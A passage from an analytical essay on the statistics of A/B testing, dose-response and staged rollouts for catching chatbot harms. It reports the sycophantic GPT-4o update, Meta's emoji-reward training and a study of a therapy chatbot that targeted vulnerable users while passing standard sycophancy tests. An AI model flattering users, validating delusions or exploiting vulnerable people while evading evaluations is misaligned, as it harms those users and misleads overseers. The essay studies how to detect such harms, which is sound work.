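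Adding an arm at half weight can separate these cases. Kohavi, Longbotham and Walker (2010) describe tests with several variants along a single axis as a common extension of the A/B test. The company compares the middle arm's average with the midpoint of the other two. These should match if the effect follows a straight line, and differ by δ/2 if it comes from a jump on either side of the middle arm. Detecting that gap with the usual 80 percent chance takes about 48σ²/δ² people per arm, three times the standard number. In the example, that is 1.2 million people in each of three arms, compared with 400,000 in each of two.

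The company also has to assign the doses at random. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024), a study of the music service Pandora, points out that the number of adverts people get can depend on their own behaviour, so comparing people who got many with people who got few can mislead. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 21-month Pandora experiment in which methods without random assignment often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

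Meta has run a live test of this kind on a chatbot's training objective. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a reply with a heart emoji. They gave its score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in training, kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed, and randomly assigned users to the three resulting models. Heart reactions rose by 9.7 percent at a weight of 0.1 and by 28 percent at 0.3. The increase was almost proportional to the weight, since tripling 9.7 percent gives about 29 percent.

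The helpfulness score fell further at the higher weight, while the safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights. Most of the loss in safety may therefore occur at weights below 0.1, which the experiment did not test. Both scores came from reward models, so they are proxies too. Over-optimization also taught the model to end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", perhaps because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation.

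Even the straight line for hearts is less certain than it looks, because only about 0.1 percent of messages get a heart. Each arm had at least a million prompts. With exactly a million, the control arm would have about 1,000 hearts, and the 9.7 percent gain would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

With more doses, a company can fit both a smooth curve and a jump to the same data and compare how well each fits. For example, it could run five arms with a million users each.

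| Weight on ratings | Harmed users observed | Best straight line | Best single jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 964 | 1,003 |
| 0.25 | 1,010 | 1,022 | 1,003 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,003 |
| 0.75 | 1,190 | 1,138 | 1,195 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,196 | 1,195 |

To score each model, the company squares the gap between each observed and predicted count, divides by the predicted count and adds up the results. A lower score means a better fit. The straight line scores 9.8 and the jump scores 0.1. If the line were correct, a score of 9.8 or higher would occur about 2 percent of the time.

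The jump model has an advantage over the line because it has three adjustable constants (a level before, a level after and a location) to the line's two. Akaike's information criterion, a standard correction, adds 2 points per constant, which leaves the jump ahead, 6.1 to 13.8 (lower is better). That correction is a little too lenient here because the fitting procedure searched for the best location. But a parabola, which also has three constants, fits much worse than the jump, scoring about 7.0 before the correction.

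These results can't distinguish a jump at 0.6 from a smooth but very steep rise between 0.5 and 0.75. That would take more arms between those two weights. The equal counts at 0 and 0.5 also do not rule out a real difference of up to about 88 harmed users per million, or a narrow band of weights between them where harm rises and then falls again.

As with curves A and B, the test can rule out a threshold only within the range of doses it covers. Sharma and colleagues give an example from outside live testing. They used a preference model, a reward model trained on judgments about which answers are better, to choose among up to 32 drafts of each reply. Increasing the number of drafts had little effect on how often the chosen reply supported disempowerment, their term for distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. But 32 drafts is a dose of only about 1.6 on Gao and colleagues' scale, and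 training can reach much higher doses.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between May 2024 and early May 2025. For each update, it tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for launch. The April 2025 candidate combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI says the new signal from users' ratings is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

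The candidate then went through several kinds of review. It generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The small A/B test, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, favoured the new model. OpenAI reports that experts who spent time talking to the model were uneasy but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some of the experts were more worried about changes in tone and style.

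The New York Times gives a less forgiving account of the testers' warning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the newspaper's reporting, the candidate known internally as "HH" won its A/B tests because users returned more often. The team responsible for the model's tone called HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The accounts agree that OpenAI followed the favourable numbers over its experts' concerns, a decision it has since called wrong.

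OpenAI expected users to notice little, so it did not announce the update in advance. Users soon complained in public. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes one user to whom ChatGPT had said, "you just said something deep as hell without flinching." To reduce the flattery quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) the night before it began restoring the old model.

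OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to improve its A/B tests, announce even subtle updates and publish known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

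Most of these reforms address the failure to measure sycophancy. None commits OpenAI to testing combinations of changes, although the company suspects that a combination caused the problem.

### Scoring the proxy

Thumbs-up ratings were part of both the new training objective and the test of whether that objective worked. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well on a measure of approval, whether or not it serves its users better. Han and colleagues' reward model has the same limitation. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in heart reactions. The reward model is therefore an excellent predictor of the proxy, but this correlation is little evidence of how well it predicts the target.

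A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is a clear example because everyone could agree that the change was bad. The bug gave people very poor search results, but Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more adverts because the adverts had become more useful relative to the search results. Both numbers were among Bing's main measures of success, so an automatic rule based on them would have approved the change.

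Kohavi and colleagues solved the problem by splitting the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session)

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Random assignment fixes the number of users in each arm, so a test can't show whether the change attracts more users. More queries per session often mean people are struggling, though fewer can mean they have given up. More sessions per user suggest that people were satisfied enough to come back, so Bing made sessions per user a key part of its evaluation criterion. If sessions per user fall by 5 percent and queries per session rise by 16 percent, total queries rise by 10 percent even though people are returning less often.

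A chatbot company can't simply copy this solution. People usually return to a search engine because earlier searches worked, but they may return to a chatbot for flattery as well as for useful answers. If The Decoder's summary is right, people did come back more often to the sycophantic GPT-4o.

Ratings reveal harm mainly when users recognize it. In a separate set of rated Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that conflicted with their values. Many users in this last group expressed regret. Measuring the target therefore requires evidence beyond the user's immediate rating, such as independent checks of the chatbot's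 claims or a later interview about what happened.

### Changes that are harmless separately

Suppose a company tests a ratings signal and a memory feature separately. The old model gives sycophantic answers to 10 percent of test questions. Either change alone raises this to 11 percent, which the company accepts. If the effects add up, the rate with both changes will be 12 percent. But memory might give the model more personal material to flatter people with, and the actual rate could be 25 percent.

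A *factorial test* can reveal this, because it includes every combination:

| | Old memory | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Without ratings signal** | 10% | 11% |
| **With ratings signal** | 11% | 25% |

The interaction is the effect of the ratings signal with the new memory, minus its effect with the old memory. Here that is (25 − 11) − (11 − 10) = 13 percentage points. Testing each change separately never produces the 25 percent cell, so no amount of data from such tests can reveal the interaction. (These figures are invented. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.)

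Finding an interaction takes four times as many people as finding a simple effect of the same size. The estimate combines four noisy averages instead of two, so each cell needs twice as many people, and there are twice as many cells. But every participant provides information about both changes, so the same test also estimates each change's average effect efficiently.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional change, so five changes produce 32 models and ten produce 1,024. Combinations of web page changes, such as fonts and colours, are easy to produce, but each combination of changes to a training objective requires a separate training run. One round of training in Han and colleagues' study took 256 high-end processors one to two days, so 32 such models would take roughly 8,000 to 16,000 processor-days. The company can, however, measure sycophancy on fixed test questions before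 any user sees these models.

A fractional factorial test saves money by leaving out some combinations. With five changes, 16 well-chosen models are enough to estimate every separate effect and every interaction between two changes, assuming that interactions among three or more are negligible. OpenAI's explanation gives a reason to doubt that assumption. If each of the five changes slightly weakens the primary reward signal, and behaviour changes sharply only once any four are present, every pair and every trio would look harmless.

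Adding the changes one after another can test for this kind of threshold with only six models, counting the original. The number of changes acts as the dose, and in this example sycophancy would jump at the fourth addition. The test shows when sycophancy jumps for one order of additions, but the jump might come sooner in another order if some changes matter more than others.

OpenAI's final A/B test used the combined model, so detecting the sycophancy didn't require a factorial design. Such a design would have helped OpenAI work out which changes to remove.

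### Effects that take months to appear

Some harms develop only as people learn from experience. Google found that people who see poor adverts gradually become less likely to click on any advert, an effect it calls ads blindness. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the adverts people previously viewed or clicked drives this learning. A short test that adds more adverts therefore records the extra revenue but misses most of the later decline in clicks.

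Running the test for longer doesn't isolate the learned effect, because the immediate effect of showing more adverts is larger and keeps changing with the season and other updates. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two designs that do. In the first, called a *post-period*, both groups get the same version after the test ends, so any remaining difference must come from what people learned during the test. The second adds a group that gets the new version for one day only, with a fresh random selection of people each day. This group and the long-term users of the new version see the same thing that day, so comparing them isolates the effect of the long-term users' history.

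A post-period also directly tests for hysteresis in people. A chatbot company could return everyone to the old model and keep measuring. If the groups converge, the harm wears off, but if they stay apart, it persists even after the old model is restored.

In Google's studies, which usually lasted about three months, people's willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Google later cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for both users and the business.

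Sigerson and colleagues report that when a social media company changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily active users may take about a month to reach half its final size. If such an effect follows an exponential curve, a one-week test captures 15 percent of it, a two-week test 28 percent and a three-month test 88 percent. A company would therefore need about 13 times as many people to detect the effect in a two-week test as it would need to detect it at full size.

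However, short tests usually get the direction right. Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most of the experts did not consider reversals a common problem. The experts also thought that published work exaggerates reversals because reversals make interesting stories. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 percent of 200 tests.

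But they singled out changes to content quality as an exception. Facebook removed some quality signals, including ones against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube found the reverse when it demoted "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

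Flattery is plausibly like clickbait, appealing at first and possibly disappointing later. If so, the generally good record of short tests is little reason to trust them for a chatbot trained on ratings. Even the two-year Facebook study measured activity, and a dependent user can stay active indefinitely.

Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key measures, running a test for longer did not narrow the confidence interval. They also warn against reading a trend into the first few days, because a running average often drifts in one direction by chance.

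### Averages that hide a small group

A loss of 0.5 among the 2 percent of users who are vulnerable becomes an average loss of 0.01 across all users. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, detecting the average loss takes 160,000 people per arm. Detecting the loss among vulnerable users alone takes only 64 of them per arm. A random sample of 3,200 people per arm should include that many, so analyzing this group separately reduces the required sample by a factor of 50.

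The company has to know which group to look at. If it checks 20 groups that the change doesn't affect, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one, assuming the checks are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent among the 20 checks, which nearly doubles the number of people needed in each group. The company should also define its groups using information from before the test, because the new model may change how people behave and therefore who appears vulnerable.

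General tests can miss harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll found that a therapy chatbot that had learned to target the few vulnerable people among its simulated users scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved such scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The model identified susceptible users from background details in the conversation. A tester can in principle use the same details, but may not know which ones matter.

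Sharma and colleagues later found, in data from real conversations, that about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 percent in software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. Rates were also higher where users showed signs of vulnerability, emotional attachment or dependence on the chatbot. A test could therefore start by reporting results separately for relationship advice, which could reveal a change that the overall average hides.

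Some harms are too rare for even a large A/B test to detect. The Decoder reports that the New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. The true number may well be higher, and the cases alone do not establish what caused each crisis. Fifty cases among 500 million weekly users would be one in ten million, so a test arm of a million people would probably contain none. A company can only learn about harms that rare by investigating individual reports.

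## Staged rollouts and extrapolation from a small share of users

A staged rollout reaches more people at each step, so it can reveal harms that are too rare for an ordinary A/B test to detect. It also raises the share of users who have the change, which matters when users affect one another. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the example of LinkedIn, which might release a feature to 1, 2, 5, 10 and then 20 percent of its users over five days and measure the results throughout.

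Each stage measures one point on a curve F(p), the average outcome across the whole population, including people without the change, when a randomly chosen share p has it. F(0) is the outcome before the rollout, and the effect of a full launch is F(1) − F(0). The measurements in LinkedIn's schedule stop at p = 0.2, so the company has to infer the rest of the curve.

### What a stage without incidents rules out

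Suppose 3,000 users get the change and none of them comes to severe harm. If the true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The *rule of three* generalizes this calculation. If no events occur among n people, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n. Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. For a chatbot with 500 million users, a trial of 3,000 could not rule out severe harm to 500,000 people.

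Larger stages tighten the limit quickly. One percent of 500 million users is 5 million people. If none of them is harmed, the upper limit is 0.6 per million, or 300 people harmed after a full launch.

That calculation assumes the company would have noticed a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no adverse effects" result to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked and for how long. A harm that takes a month to develop will not show up in a five-day rollout, however many people the rollout reaches. The calculation also assumes that each user's risk stays the same as more people get the change, which there is often reason to doubt.

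### Recovering the full effect from early readings

The sample-size calculations for A/B tests assumed no *interference*, meaning that users don't affect one another's outcomes, but they often do. *Limitations of design-based causal inference and A/B testing* (2017) warns against the temptation to rely on large samples instead of making assumptions about how the interference works.

Suppose people consult a chatbot about their quarrels with friends, and 10 percent of these quarrels end the friendship. A new, more flattering version adds 0.5 percentage points to that risk for each side that uses it, and another 4 points if both sides do, because then neither will back down. If a random share p of users has the new version, both sides have it in a share p² of quarrels, so the percentage of quarrels that end the friendship is F(p) = 10 + p + 4p². A full launch (p = 1) therefore raises the risk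 from 10 to 15 percent.

An A/B comparison at the 20 percent stage would find a much smaller effect. Users of the new version face a risk only 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.3 points higher than other users do, because most of them are quarrelling with somebody who still has the old version. Adding users would make the 1.3 estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5.

The readings of F contain more information. They are 10 at the start, 10.14 at the 10 percent stage and 10.36 at the 20 percent stage. A straight line through the first and last readings predicts an effect of 1.8 points at full launch. A quadratic through all three predicts exactly 5 points.

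Cortez and colleagues generalized this calculation. They assume that each person's outcome is a baseline plus contributions from groups of people who all have the change, and that no such group has more than β members. A group of s people all have the change with probability pˢ, so F is a polynomial in p of degree at most β. It can be determined from β + 1 readings, counting the one at zero, without knowing who is connected to whom. For example, β = 5 would be reasonable for a feature that puts up to five people in a shared online room, and the five LinkedIn stages plus the baseline give the six readings needed.

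Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. In the quarrel example, if the 20 percent reading is 0.1 points too high, the predicted effect rises from 5 points to 9.5. The same error in the 10 percent reading lowers the prediction to −3, which would make the new chatbot seem to save friendships. Even with a million quarrels measured at each stage, the prediction's margin of error is about 6 points either way.

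Higher degrees allow much more variance. For degree β and evenly spaced stages up to a share p, Cortez and colleagues prove a bound on the variance that grows like (β/p)^(2β). When p is 0.2, that factor is 25 for β = 1, 10,000 for β = 2 and about 11 million for β = 3. They recommend choosing a low β when the true one is unknown, although this biases the prediction if larger groups interact. Their estimates were right on average in simulations, but the simulated outcomes came from a model with the same degree that the estimates assumed.

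The readings also come from different days. If friends quarrel more bitterly in December, a seasonal rise of 0.1 points distorts the extrapolation as much as a measurement error of the same size. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Trencséni, 2026) simulated a simpler extrapolation, a straight line through two readings. It worked well when nothing else changed between the readings, but a small drift in users' ordinary behaviour made it very inaccurate. An A/B test avoids this problem because it measures both groups over the same period.

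### Twenty contacts and a threshold of eight

Cortez and colleagues acknowledge that a low β generally excludes threshold models, in which nothing happens to a person until enough contacts have the change. A worked case shows how badly the method can then fail. Suppose everyone has 20 contacts and suffers a harm once at least 8 of them have the change. If contacts get it independently, the share of people harmed is the probability of at least 8 successes in 20 trials, each with probability p:

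F(p) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 8 to k = 20

| Share with the change | Share harmed | People harmed out of 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000000001% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0000003% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.0003% | 1,400 |
| 10% | 0.04% | 208,000 |
| 20% | 3.2% | 16 million |
| 40% | 58% | 292 million |
| 60% | 98% | 489 million |
| 100% | 100% | 500 million |

At the 1 percent stage, the change has reached 5 million people and harmed none of them. The rule of three would put the upper limit at 300 cases of harm after a full launch, but the full launch harms all 500 million users.

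Extrapolation does little better, even with perfect readings. A quadratic through the readings at 0, 5 and 10 percent predicts that a full launch will harm about 8 percent of people. A cubic that also uses the 20 percent reading predicts about 850 percent. A fifth-degree polynomial through the baseline and all five LinkedIn stages predicts nearly 18,000 percent. An estimate of 850 percent is obviously wrong, but 8 percent looks plausible, and a company might decide to accept that much harm.

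The correct polynomial has degree 20, so 21 exact readings would recover it. But with stages up to 20 percent, the variance factor would be (20/0.2)⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, and no real measurement is precise enough for that.

The company can still get a warning from the early readings by looking at how fast the harm grows. If every interacting group adds to the harm, doubling p can multiply the harm by at most 2^β, which is two for separate individuals, four for pairs and eight for groups of three. Between 5 and 10 percent, the number of people harmed rises about 145-fold. Since 2⁷ is 128, groups of at least eight must be involved, and a team that noticed this would have good reason to stop at 10 percent.

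Whether the team could notice the extra cases depends on how common the harm already is. If 0.1 percent of people would suffer it without the change, the team should expect 500,000 cases. The extra 1,400 at the 5 percent stage would be indistinguishable from seasonal variation, but the extra 208,000 at the 10 percent stage would be a rise of more than 40 percent. To see that rise, the team would have to track the whole population over time. An A/B comparison would show no difference at any stage, because users with and without the change have, on average, the same number of contacts who have it.

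Researchers can also extrapolate without fitting a polynomial. In *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026) used successive periods of a rollout to learn how each period's outcomes depend on the previous period's outcomes and on who has the change. They then projected outcomes forward as if everyone had it. They tested this on two field experiments, with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants on one side of a service market (the side drivers are on in a ride-hailing service). On all three measures, their estimates had the same direction as those from a method that used the actual network of contacts. The two methods also agreed on statistical significance for the main measure.

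That is encouraging for companies that lack data on how their users are connected. But the benchmark was another estimate, not the result of a full launch. The method also relies on the mechanism of interference staying the same over time, and it estimates that mechanism only from the levels of adoption the experiment reached. If the mechanism changes at a higher level of adoption, data from the earlier periods won't show the change.

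### Comparing the A/B difference across stages

Detecting interference is easier than predicting the effect of a full launch. Without interference, the difference between users with and without the change should be about the same at every stage. In the quarrel example, the difference grows from 0.9 points at the 10 percent stage to 1.3 at the 20 percent stage. In a market where participants compete, it usually shrinks because an advantage is worth less once rivals have it too.

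Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, turned this observation into a statistical test that LinkedIn uses. (They are a different group from the Han and colleagues who trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions.) In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Take the users who had the change at both of two stages, and pair each with a user who had it at neither.
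2. Compute the difference in outcomes within each pair at each stage, and record how much the average difference moved between the stages.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two stages' results, then recompute the movement.
4. Repeat the third step many times and count how often the shuffled data move at least as much as the real data.

If 9 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real movement, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 1 percent. Shuffling works as a test because swapping the stages should make no difference if there is no interference.

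LinkedIn can measure effects on its advertising market properly by splitting the market into two halves with separate budgets, but it can run only one such experiment at a time, and teams wait weeks for a slot. Features normally go to 1, 5, 10 and 25 percent of users before the main measurement at 50 percent. LinkedIn runs the interference test after the 25 percent stage and gives priority for the split-market experiment to the features with the strongest signs of interference.

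One of these features improved the information that advertisers use to target members. At first, the few members with better profiles attracted more adverts than other members. The difference shrank as more members got better profiles, because advertisers' total budgets had hardly grown. The test on the 10 and 25 percent stages confirmed strong interference. A company that relied on the early stages would have expected a large increase in adverts shown, but the feature was mostly moving adverts from some members to others.

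The simple test assumes that events between the stages affect everyone equally and that the effects of one stage do not carry over into the next. Slow learning breaks both assumptions. If people gradually tire of a feature, the difference shrinks over time even when users don't influence each other, and the test gives a false positive. Han and colleagues offer a more general version that drops these assumptions and checks whether, for example, the treatment of a user's friends helps predict changes in outcomes for users whose own treatment stayed the same. A poor guess about which connections matter makes this version less likely to find interference but does not produce false positives. In simulations on a real friendship network of 1,657 people at an American college, the simple version detected interference more often, partly because the share of a user's friends who were treated varies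 much more between stages than between users.

A reassuring result from the simple test is weaker evidence than an alarm, because the test can miss effects that spread between users. In Trencséni's main model, users post more when their friends do. Suppose each extra post prompts a user's friends to write half a post more between them, those posts prompt a quarter of a post, and so on. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2. But friends prompt equally many posts from users with and without the change, so these posts cancel out of the A/B comparison. The measured difference is 1, half the full effect, at every stage of the rollout and however long the test runs, so comparing stages reveals no change. The test fails in the same way in the 20-contact example, where the difference is always zero.

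Trencséni also simulated contagion, in which people adopt a behaviour once a certain fraction of their friends have adopted it. When the share of users given the feature is below a critical level, the spread stalls and an A/B test measures almost the whole effect of a launch. Above that level, nearly everyone adopts the behaviour, including the control group, so the test measures almost no effect. Trencséni recommends treating it as a warning sign if the difference between the two groups shrinks as the rollout grows.

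With contagion, the warning may come too late. Suppose again that everyone has 20 contacts and a threshold of 8, but that people who cross the threshold now push their own contacts towards it. The formula that Trencséni uses to locate the switch puts it at about 19 percent, provided that a person's contacts are not also contacts of each other. At the 10 percent stage the behaviour has reached about 0.04 percent of the users without the feature, far too few to change the A/B difference noticeably. At 20 percent it reaches practically all of them. LinkedIn's usual step from 10 to 25 percent would go straight past the switch. (Where friends know each other, as they usually do, Trencséni found that the switch comes earlier and is less sharp.)

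### When the rollout favours the wrong algorithm

Interference can reverse the result of an A/B test as well as shrink the measured effect. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that a test comparing two learning algorithms can pick the worse one when both learn from the same pool of user data.

A hypothetical website recommends one of two cleaning companies. The good one satisfies 80 percent of its customers and the bad one 20 percent, but the website has to learn this from ratings of 1 or 0. A *greedy* algorithm tries each company once and then always recommends the one with the higher average. There is a 4 percent chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the good company's first customer is unhappy and the bad company's first customer is happy. The good company's average then stays at 0 while the bad company's stays above 0, so the algorithm never recommends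 the good company again.

An exploring algorithm avoids this trap by sometimes recommending the company that looks worse. The website now runs an A/B test and trains both algorithms on everybody's ratings. Ratings from the exploring algorithm's customers show which company is better, but some of those customers get worse recommendations as a result of the experiments. The greedy algorithm learns from the same ratings without experimenting on its own customers, so they do better and it wins the test. If the website then gives the greedy algorithm to everyone, exploration stops.

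Li and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always making the best recommendation. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of customers. When it shares data with a standard exploring algorithm, its regret stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of customers. The expected A/B result therefore has the wrong sign, favouring the greedy algorithm. In the cases they analysed where the worse algorithm does badly because it explores too much, the sign is correct, since sharing data does not fix the excess exploration.

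Li and colleagues cite a field experiment by Brennan and colleagues in which a recommendation system showed some users more recent content. Control users also began to consume more recent content, although their algorithm had not changed, because it was learning from the treated users' data. A chatbot company that trains its old and new models on ratings from all its users could have the same problem.

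Their proposed safeguard is to track the average outcome over all users as the rollout expands. If one algorithm looks better but this average falls as its share grows, the comparison may have the wrong sign. They show that for the greedy algorithm such a fall must occur at some point on the way to full launch, because at 100 percent it runs without the exploring algorithm. But the fall may come very late. With 99 percent of a million customers on the greedy algorithm, 10,000 would still be on the exploring one, probably more than enough to tell two such different companies apart. A rollout that stops at 20 or even 50 percent could easily miss the decline.

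### Giving the change to whole communities

When a small rollout is random, few people have many contacts who receive the change. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2025) examines a design that concentrates the change by first selecting part of the population and then running the rollout only there. To expose 10 percent of its users, a company could select 20 percent and give the change to half of them in steps. It could then take readings with up to 50 percent of the selected group exposed, instead of 10 percent of all users. For β = 3, this reduces the factor that magnifies errors from 30⁶, or 729 million, to 6⁶, or about 47,000.

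Testing a change on a small share of users biases the estimate of its full effect. Selected users have contacts outside the group who cannot get the change, so the experiment misses whatever those contacts would have contributed. If all the contributions have the same sign, the estimate is too small. Selecting whole clusters of connected people reduces this loss because fewer of their contacts are outside the group.

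Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues tested the design with simulated outcomes on a real network of Amazon products that customers bought together. With β = 3 and 10 percent of the network treated, the ordinary rollout had a mean squared error of 38. Selecting the group at random reduced the error to 0.32, and selecting clusters of products with similar features reduced it to 0.22. Clusters based on the network cut about a fifth as many connections, and giving the change to everything in the selected clusters reduced the error to 0.024. Most of the improvement therefore required no knowledge of the network, although achieving the lowest error did. For simpler interference, with β of 1 or 2, the version without clusters brought little or no gain.

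Giving a change to everyone in a cluster can also expose a threshold that a thin rollout would miss. In the original example, without contagion, suppose 16 of each person's 20 contacts belong to the same community. If everyone in the community gets the change, they all pass the threshold of 8, even if nobody outside it has the change. If only 6 contacts are local and 1 percent of outsiders have the change, fewer than 1 percent of the community's members reach the threshold, and the trial wrongly looks safe. A company therefore needs to know roughly how many of each person's relevant contacts are in the same cluster.

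Clusters also make the results noisier. People in a community tend to resemble each other, so the people in 50 selected communities may differ from the rest of the population by chance much more than the same number of people selected individually would. Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that cutting few connections conflicts with making a fair comparison, because it produces communities of similar people, while a fair comparison needs communities that resemble one another. In Trencséni's simulations, clusters reduced the total error on networks with real communities but hardly helped on random networks. Large clusters increased the error on networks dominated by a few very well-connected users.

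The people in the selected communities also get the full dose. If the communities contain 1 percent of 500 million users, crossing the threshold in the example harms 5 million people, whereas no one is harmed if the same number of users are chosen at random. A single community of 10,000 would reveal the same threshold with far less harm, provided its members are connected in much the same way as other users.

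## Effects that small tests miss because they need wide adoption

The quarrelling friends and the threshold of eight contacts were invented examples, but real systems have also had effects that a small trial would have missed. These effects arise in at least four ways: outsiders adapt once a change reaches enough of their audience, competitors' systems respond to one another, a shared capacity runs out, or AI agents that do well alone do badly in groups.

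### Facebook's ranking and the people who wrote for it

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the company's main stream of posts, would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. The stated aim was to improve users' well-being. Facebook's proxy for well-being was a points system, which Hagey and Horwitz describe from internal documents in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A post earned 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a significant comment, so ten significant comments from angry readers counted as much as 300 likes.

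Publishers and political parties soon changed what they posted. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while articles on self-care struggled, and that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In April 2019 Facebook's researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had gone from 50 percent negative posts to 80 percent because of the new ranking. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. All these people had reasons to blame Facebook, but the Polish party was also admitting that it had made its own posts nastier.

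A trial on 1 percent of users would have given nobody a reason to change what they write. Suppose a harsh post reaches twice as many people as a mild one under the new ranking and the same number under the old, but its tone puts off 10 percent of readers under both. If a share p of a party's followers have the new ranking, switching from mild to harsh posts multiplies its audience by 0.9 × (1 + p). The party loses about 9 percent of its audience when p is 1 percent, breaks even when p is about 11 percent, and gains 80 percent at full launch. The trial would therefore have measured how the new ranking reorders the posts people already write, but missed the change in what they write.

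Facebook's tests in August 2018 mostly favoured the new ranking. People spent less time on the platform, as the company had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. In repeated surveys that summer, which came closer to measuring the target, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Facebook later tested undoing parts of the change. An internal post, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, describes a one-month test on 4 percent of users in most of the countries that the company considered most at risk of violence, excluding the United States. Three percent got one of three changes, and 1 percent served as the control group. One of the changes removed "downstream MSI", which promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. A test this small also can't show whether parties would write milder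 posts if Facebook removed the incentive for everyone, because they still write for the 96 percent or more of users outside the test.

Facebook had already removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts in spring 2020, after seeing less false content in early tests. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it reduced engagement. At least one fix seems not to have reduced activity. After Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post report.

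In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a company spokesperson replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades, and that engaging with friends and family was good for people. Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer the narrower claim that parties changed their posts to suit the ranking.

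Nobody compared what parties posted at different levels of adoption, so the evidence does not show a threshold. Each party may have its own break-even point, as in the example. If these points vary widely, total hostile content rises gradually as the new ranking spreads.

### Petrol stations whose software learns from each other

Pricing software can adapt to a rival's software without anyone deciding that it should. This software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting it raised profit margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

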